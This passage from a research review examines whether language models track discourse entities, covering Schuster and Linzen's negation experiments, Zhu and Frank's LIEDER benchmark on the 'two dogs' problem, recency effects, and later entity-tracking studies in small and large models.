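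These results partly support the idea that the model stores a record. It marks each fact with a number that shows whom the fact is about, and later uses that number to find the fact, but it doesn't seem to gather everything about Brad in one place. However, the texts are synthetic, and in a collection of real documents the signal appeared when the passages resembled the training stories.

The indices resemble the labels in Heim's rule, where a new entity takes an unused number and an old one keeps its own. But Dai and colleagues did not investigate how models assign them, and nobody seems to have tested whether they affect the new-or-old distinction. Researchers could test this by removing the index from "dog" in "A dog stopped at the gate", recomputing everything that follows, and running the classification probe on the next mention. If the model relies on the index, the probe's output should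 move towards "new" for both "the dog" and "the animal", and should move further than after a random change of the same size. If the model relies on repeated words, the probe should still classify "the dog" as old.

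## Whether models act as if a new entity has been introduced

If a model keeps track of which entities a text has introduced, this should affect its predictions of what comes next. A sentence about "the dog" should be more likely after "John owns a dog" than after "John doesn't own a dog". Researchers can test this without a probe, because a causal language model gives a probability to every possible next word. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole continuation *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ after a context *c*:

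P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ | *c*) = P(*w*₁ | *c*) × P(*w*₂ | *c*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *c*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁).

A model "prefers" one continuation to another if it gives the first a higher probability. Unlike probing, comparing these probabilities shows whether information about entities affects the model's output, but it doesn't show where or in what form the model stores that information.

### A dog that John doesn't own

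*When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity* (Schuster and Linzen, 2022) reports the first careful tests of this kind, which used four sizes of GPT-2 (2019) and the original GPT-3 (2020).

Their first experiment used pairs of contexts like the two about John, followed by "It has a red collar". Comparing the raw probabilities of that sentence could mislead, because a model may strongly expect something else after one of the contexts, which lowers the probability of everything else. They therefore added a control sentence, "It is not a big deal", which makes sense after both contexts because "it" doesn't refer to a dog. For each context they computed

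share = P(collar sentence | *c*) / [P(collar sentence | *c*) + P(control sentence | *c*)].

Suppose that after "John owns a dog", the collar sentence has a probability of 0.001 and the control 0.0001, and that after "John doesn't own a dog", they have probabilities of 0.002 and 0.006. The collar sentence is more probable after the second context, even though that context introduces no dog. However, its share of the two sentences' combined probability is 0.91 after the first context and only 0.25 after the second.

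The models gave the expected result for almost all of the 16 pairs with negation. They also did so when comparing "managed to" with "failed to", and plain statements with ones containing "wants to". They were at chance when comparing "I know that" with "I doubt that", where people's judgements were also mixed.

However, a model could pass this test without tracking entities if it had learned only that sentences with "it's not a big deal" often follow negated ones. The second experiment ruled this out by putting two nouns and a negation in every context, as in "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat". The model should prefer "The dog follows him wherever he goes" to the same sentence about the cat. Schuster and Linzen wrote each context in all four possible orders, which exposes some simple strategies.

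| Context | Correct noun | Always choose "dog" | Choose the last noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| owns a dog but doesn't own a cat | dog | right | wrong |
| owns a cat but doesn't own a dog | cat | wrong | wrong |
| doesn't own a cat but owns a dog | dog | right | right |
| doesn't own a dog but owns a cat | cat | wrong | right |

Both strategies are right half the time, but neither is ever right in all four orders.

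On single comparisons, every model except the smallest GPT-2 beat chance for at least three of the four types of contrast, and GPT-3 did so for all four. Scores fell a lot when models had to give the right answer in all four orders. According to Zhu and Frank, GPT-3 passed this stricter test barely more than half the time, which is still far above the 1 in 16 expected from guessing. If errors in the four orders were independent, a model that was right 84% of the time would pass about half the time (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5). So GPT-3 usually chose the right entity, but the order of the words could lead it to the wrong one. The smallest GPT-2 chose the same noun in all four orders in 52.3% of cases, compared with only 7% for GPT-3.

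Another set of continuations tested definite phrases that introduce something new. For example, "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat" can be followed by "The cat that he liked had been adopted by someone else". This cat is discourse-new even though it takes "the", so the model should prefer the noun that has not yet introduced an entity. All the GPT-2 models did worse on these continuations, and the smallest tended to prefer the wrong noun in the sentences with negation. GPT-3 stayed above chance.

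The problem also appeared in text the models wrote themselves. Schuster and Linzen had GPT-2 XL and GPT-3 continue the contexts with a sentence starting with "The", and a linguistics student marked what each sentence referred to. For both models, just over 20% of the continuations referred back to something the context hadn't introduced. For example, one context said that Chris failed to knit a bag, and GPT-3 continued with "The bag is not stuffed".

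### Four contexts and two continuations

These experiments do not show which part of the task caused the models' mistakes. To find out, Zhu and Frank built LIEDER, which uses the same noun in both halves of the context and varies how many entities the context introduces.

| Context | Dogs introduced | "The dog is very cute" | "The dogs are very cute" |
|---|---|---|---|
| John owns a dog but Mark doesn't own a dog | one | fits | odd |
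| John doesn't own a dog but Mark owns a dog | one | fits | odd |
| John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too | two | odd | fits |
| John doesn't own a dog and Mark doesn't own a dog either | none | odd | odd |

Three of the eight combinations fit and five are odd. A model should give each combination that fits a higher probability than each odd one, which makes 15 comparisons. Zhu and Frank wrote 16 versions of each combination with different nouns and verbs, or 128 examples in total. A model's score on a comparison is the share of the 16 versions it gets right.

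The comparisons depend on four requirements from linguistic theory:

- existence: "the dog" and "the dogs" need something to refer to;
- uniqueness: "the dog" needs there to be only one dog in the discourse;
- plurality: "the dogs" needs more than one;
- novelty: each "a dog" introduces another dog, as in Heim's rule for indefinites.

Zhu and Frank tested seven models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion, and OpenAI's babbage-002 and davinci-002. They also had 80 native English speakers rate how acceptable the continuations were, from 1 to 7.

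All the models did nearly perfectly when the alternative context had no dogs. They also nearly always gave "The dogs are very cute" a higher probability after the context with two dogs than after any other context. They had trouble with the singular continuation after two dogs.

### John's dog and Mark's dog

A reader who sees "The dog is very cute" after "John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too" may well ask which dog is meant. To detect this ambiguity, a model has to treat the second "a dog" as introducing a second dog, and "the dog" as appropriate only when there is one. It should then give "The dog is very cute" a lower probability here than after "John owns a dog but Mark doesn't own a dog".

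Llama 3 70B was the only model to beat chance on this comparison. Human ratings matched the theory's prediction on 12 of 16 items (75%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so the human result is not overwhelming evidence either. People can take "the dog" to mean the one mentioned last, which makes the sentence less odd than the theory predicts.

The models may have failed because they accept "the dog" even when there are two dogs, a failure of uniqueness, or because they don't register that there are two, a failure of novelty. Zhu and Frank argue in two steps that the failure is one of novelty. First, after a context with one dog, all the models nearly always preferred "The dog is very cute" to "The dogs are very cute". Zhu and Frank take this as evidence that the models have learned uniqueness, which leaves novelty as the problem.

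This step is weak because a model that had learned only that "the dogs" needs more than one dog would show the same preference, by giving the plural a lower probability. Zhu and Frank themselves classify these two comparisons as tests of plurality. A test of whether a model has learned uniqueness has to show that it gives "the dog" a lower probability when there are several dogs.

The second step is more convincing. If the models fail to register the second dog, saying that it is a different dog should help. Zhu and Frank changed the context to "John owns a dog and Mark owns a different dog", and accuracy rose significantly across the models. In another version, one man owns "two dogs" and the other owns none. The models then disfavored "The dog is very cute" more clearly than they had after two separate mentions of "a dog". So the models treat "the dog" as less suitable when the text makes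 explicit that there is more than one.

Even so, another LIEDER result is hard to explain if the models are completely insensitive to novelty. In nearly all comparisons, they gave "The dogs are very cute" a higher probability after that context than after one with a single dog. They should have had no reason to do so if they treated the two phrases as referring to the same dog. The models may have been responding to something shallower, such as the word "too" or the lack of a negation. But they may also have represented two dogs weakly, enough to make the plural more likely but not enough to rule out the singular.

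### How recency affects the hard comparison

Zhu and Frank found that all the models preferred "The dog is very cute" when the second half of the context introduced the dog. The sentence fits equally well after "John doesn't own a dog but Mark owns a dog" and after the reverse, but the models gave it a higher probability after the first in more than half of the items. In the introduction to the LIEDER paper, Zhu and Frank describe this sensitivity to distance as a difference from humans, but their human ratings show the same preference. They also reanalysed Schuster and Linzen's data and found that those models did better when the entity came later in the context.

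This preference makes the hard comparison harder. A simple model of the scores shows why. Let *S* be the logarithm of the probability of "The dog is very cute", *r* the bonus for a dog in the second half of the context, and *u* the penalty for there being two dogs. Then

*S*(only John has a dog) = *k*

*S*(only Mark has a dog) = *k* + *r*

*S*(both have a dog) = *k* + *r* − *u*,

where *k* is a constant. The hard comparison, between the first line and the third, comes out right only if *u* is greater than *r*. The comparison between the second line and the third comes out right whenever *u* is greater than zero. A model that did penalise the second dog could therefore still fail the hard comparison if its preference for recent entities was stronger.

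The results fit this pattern. Every model did better when the alternative was the context in which only Mark has a dog, while humans scored almost the same on both comparisons. So a model that scores at chance on the hard comparison may still represent the second dog, and the comparison with Mark's dog is the better measure of novelty.

Recency also affects the evidence from "two dogs". In "John owns two dogs and Mark doesn't own a dog", the dogs come in the first half, so the singular loses the recency bonus it got from Mark's dog, which could explain some of the improvement. The version with the dogs in the second half avoids this problem, but it contains the word "dog" one fewer time, which could make "the dog" less likely for a model that tends to repeat words. The version with "a different dog" has neither problem, so it is the best evidence for Zhu and Frank's explanation.

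Larger models did not always score better. In one of the two comparisons with the two-dog context, the larger Llama 2 models scored worse than the smaller ones.

### Is the probing result "in line with" LIEDER?

*New or Old?* reports that probes can classify mentions but struggle to locate them. Zhu and Frank describe this result as "in line with" their own conclusion that models lack an understanding of novelty. But the two findings concern different abilities, so that conclusion does not explain the gap between the two probes.

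In "John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too", the labelling probe should label both "a dog" phrases B-new, I-new. It could do this from the article alone, by treating "a" as the start of a new mention and the noun after it as the rest. It would then score perfectly even if the language model's vectors contained nothing to distinguish John's dog from Mark's. Conversely, the language model could represent the two dogs as completely separate, and the probe would still get both mentions wrong under exact matching if it marked only "dog".

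In the 2022 experiments, both probes did well at classifying status as new or old, and the labelling probe lost most of its score in finding the mentions. This suggests that novelty was not the problem, because a model that merged the second dog with the first would lead the probe to label the second "a dog" as old.

The probes' success doesn't contradict LIEDER either. News articles probably don't often introduce two separate things with the same indefinite phrase, so a model could treat the two as one thing every time without much effect on the probe's score. Loáiciga and colleagues didn't report results for these cases separately.

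The methods also measure different things. A probe might detect evidence of a second dog in the vectors even if that evidence doesn't lower the probability of "the dog" enough.

Linking the two more directly would require a probe for the number of entities. Researchers could train it on contexts that state the number, such as "John owns two dogs" and "John owns one dog", using the vector for the full stop. They could then apply it without retraining to "John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too." If it predicted "more than one", this would suggest that the model had represented the second dog and that its trouble in LIEDER came from how it used that information. Nobody seems to have run this experiment.

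### What later tests found

*Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, extended the approach to other ways a sentence can introduce an entity or fail to. It tested four Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models (1 to 8 billion parameters), babbage-002 and davinci-002, and compared them with people.

One test used the word "every". After "A farmer worked in the field", a text can continue with "He dreamed of the harvest". After "Every farmer worked in the field" it can't, because there is no particular farmer for "he" to refer to. But "he" is fine within the same sentence, as in "Every farmer worked in the field before he dreamed of the harvest". Splitting the sentence in two should therefore lower the probability of the continuation more with "every" than with "a". The Llama models showed this pattern in about 75% of cases, and the human participants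 showed it in nearly all.

The tests with negation showed how much the models depended on particular words. All six models gave "It was just away on the meadow" a higher probability after "The farmer owned a cow" than after "The farmer didn't own a cow". Adding "In fact" to the start of the continuation has no bearing on whether there is a cow, but when Zhu and colleagues added it, all six models gave the continuation a higher probability after the negated sentence. The human participants did not reverse their preference.

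Something similar happened with "either". The pronoun is acceptable in "Either there was no manuscript, or it was hidden by the librarian", because the second half applies only if there was a manuscript. It is not acceptable in "There was no manuscript, and it was hidden by the librarian". The models were almost always right about this pair, but they were close to chance when "either" was removed, although the meaning is the same. These results suggest that the models had learned which words tend to go with later mentions more reliably than which sentences introduce an entity.

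*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* contains the closest newer test of the two-dogs problem. Its texts give instructions that put objects in boxes, take them out or move them. The researchers found that when an object is removed, the models attach a kind of "removed" tag to its name, which makes them less likely to name it later. The tag doesn't depend on which box the object was in, so it works as long as every object has a different name, but it should fail if two boxes contain objects with the same name.

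To check this, the researchers wrote 300 texts. In one example, Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, the pill in Box 0 is removed, and the model has to state what Box 3 contains. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the remaining pill in 56% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 27%. Erasing the tag at the most effective layer restored the missing object in almost three quarters of the failures. Most failures therefore came from the models applying the removal of one pill to the other as well.

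This is stronger evidence than LIEDER's that a model can confuse two entities with the same name, because it includes a mechanism and an intervention. But the wording of the texts may have contributed to the confusion, since they call the object "the pill" in both boxes, and a second "the pill" would normally refer to the same pill as the first. Putting "a pill" in one box and "another pill" in the other would be a fairer test. The larger model's lower error rate suggests that the problem shrinks as models improve, but a comparison of two models of different types is weak evidence for this.

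### Entity tracking in smaller models

Other recent work finds that models of modest size can follow entities quite well, as long as the entities have different names. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, wrote short stories in which someone tidies a room. In one, Emma puts a wallet into a bag and then moves the wallet to a box. The model should assign a higher probability to her later picking up the wallet from the box than from the bag. The hardest stories have four objects and four locations.

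Guessing between the two continuations would give 50% accuracy. The Pythia models' accuracy rose steadily from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. People scored 79.3% in a similar task with limited reading time, and Drożdż and Heilbron report that models reached this level at 410 million parameters. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, were close to perfect even on the hardest stories. People's accuracy fell from 89% on the simplest stories to 76% on the hardest ones they read.

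Earlier studies, which used boxes and objects, found reliable tracking only in much larger models, with at least 7 billion parameters and a lot of training on computer code. Drożdż and Heilbron suggest that those tests were more like running a program than reading a story. Familiar associations can't explain their own results, because accuracy hardly changed when they replaced the objects' names with invented words like "pothlard" or unlikely ones like "volcano".

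Some of the stories need little tracking, though. In the simplest ones, the wrong continuation names a location that the story hasn't mentioned, so a model could succeed by repeating a word. In the wallet story, it could succeed by choosing the last location mentioned. The harder stories are better evidence because they mention other objects and locations in between.

Larger models don't necessarily track entities better when they have little training data. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) reports results on another entity tracking test for models with 58 to 705 million parameters, trained on 10 or 37 million words. They scored 13% to 25%, and the larger models had no consistent advantage. The tests are too different to compare these scores directly with Pythia's. But Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens, thousands of times as much text, so the figure of 410 million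 parameters probably applies only to models trained on a lot of text.

None of this settles the question about the two dogs. Drożdż and Heilbron's stories contain one key, one photo and one scarf, so a model can tell the objects apart by name and never has to decide whether a second "a key" refers to another key. The stories test whether a model can follow where a named object goes, not whether it can work out how many objects there are.

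### Testing current models

LIEDER's results cover models from 2024 and earlier, and nobody seems to have run it on a model released in 2025 or 2026. Zhu and Frank expected later models to do better, and the best model they tested, Llama 3 70B, was already above chance on the hard comparison. Today's leading models could very probably say that John and Mark have two dogs between them, but a correct answer to a direct question wouldn't show that the model takes both dogs into account whenever it predicts the next word.

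The answers to direct questions about entities also depend on what counts as an entity. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash how many distinct entities there are in "The lawyer that the judge that the mayor appointed questioned prepared his case". The model answered four, counting the lawyer, the judge, the mayor and the case. The answer key listed three, which seems to leave out the case. If an entity is anything that a text can refer back to, the model was right, since the next sentence could begin with "The case".

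LIEDER avoids this problem because it compares probabilities, but companies don't always make these available, which is why Zhu and Frank couldn't test OpenAI's newer models. Researchers can still calculate the probabilities for any open-weight model, and repeating LIEDER's main test on current ones would take little compute because it has only 128 short examples. The most useful version would use many more than 16 items and report the comparison with Mark's dog separately, so that recency doesn't affect the result.
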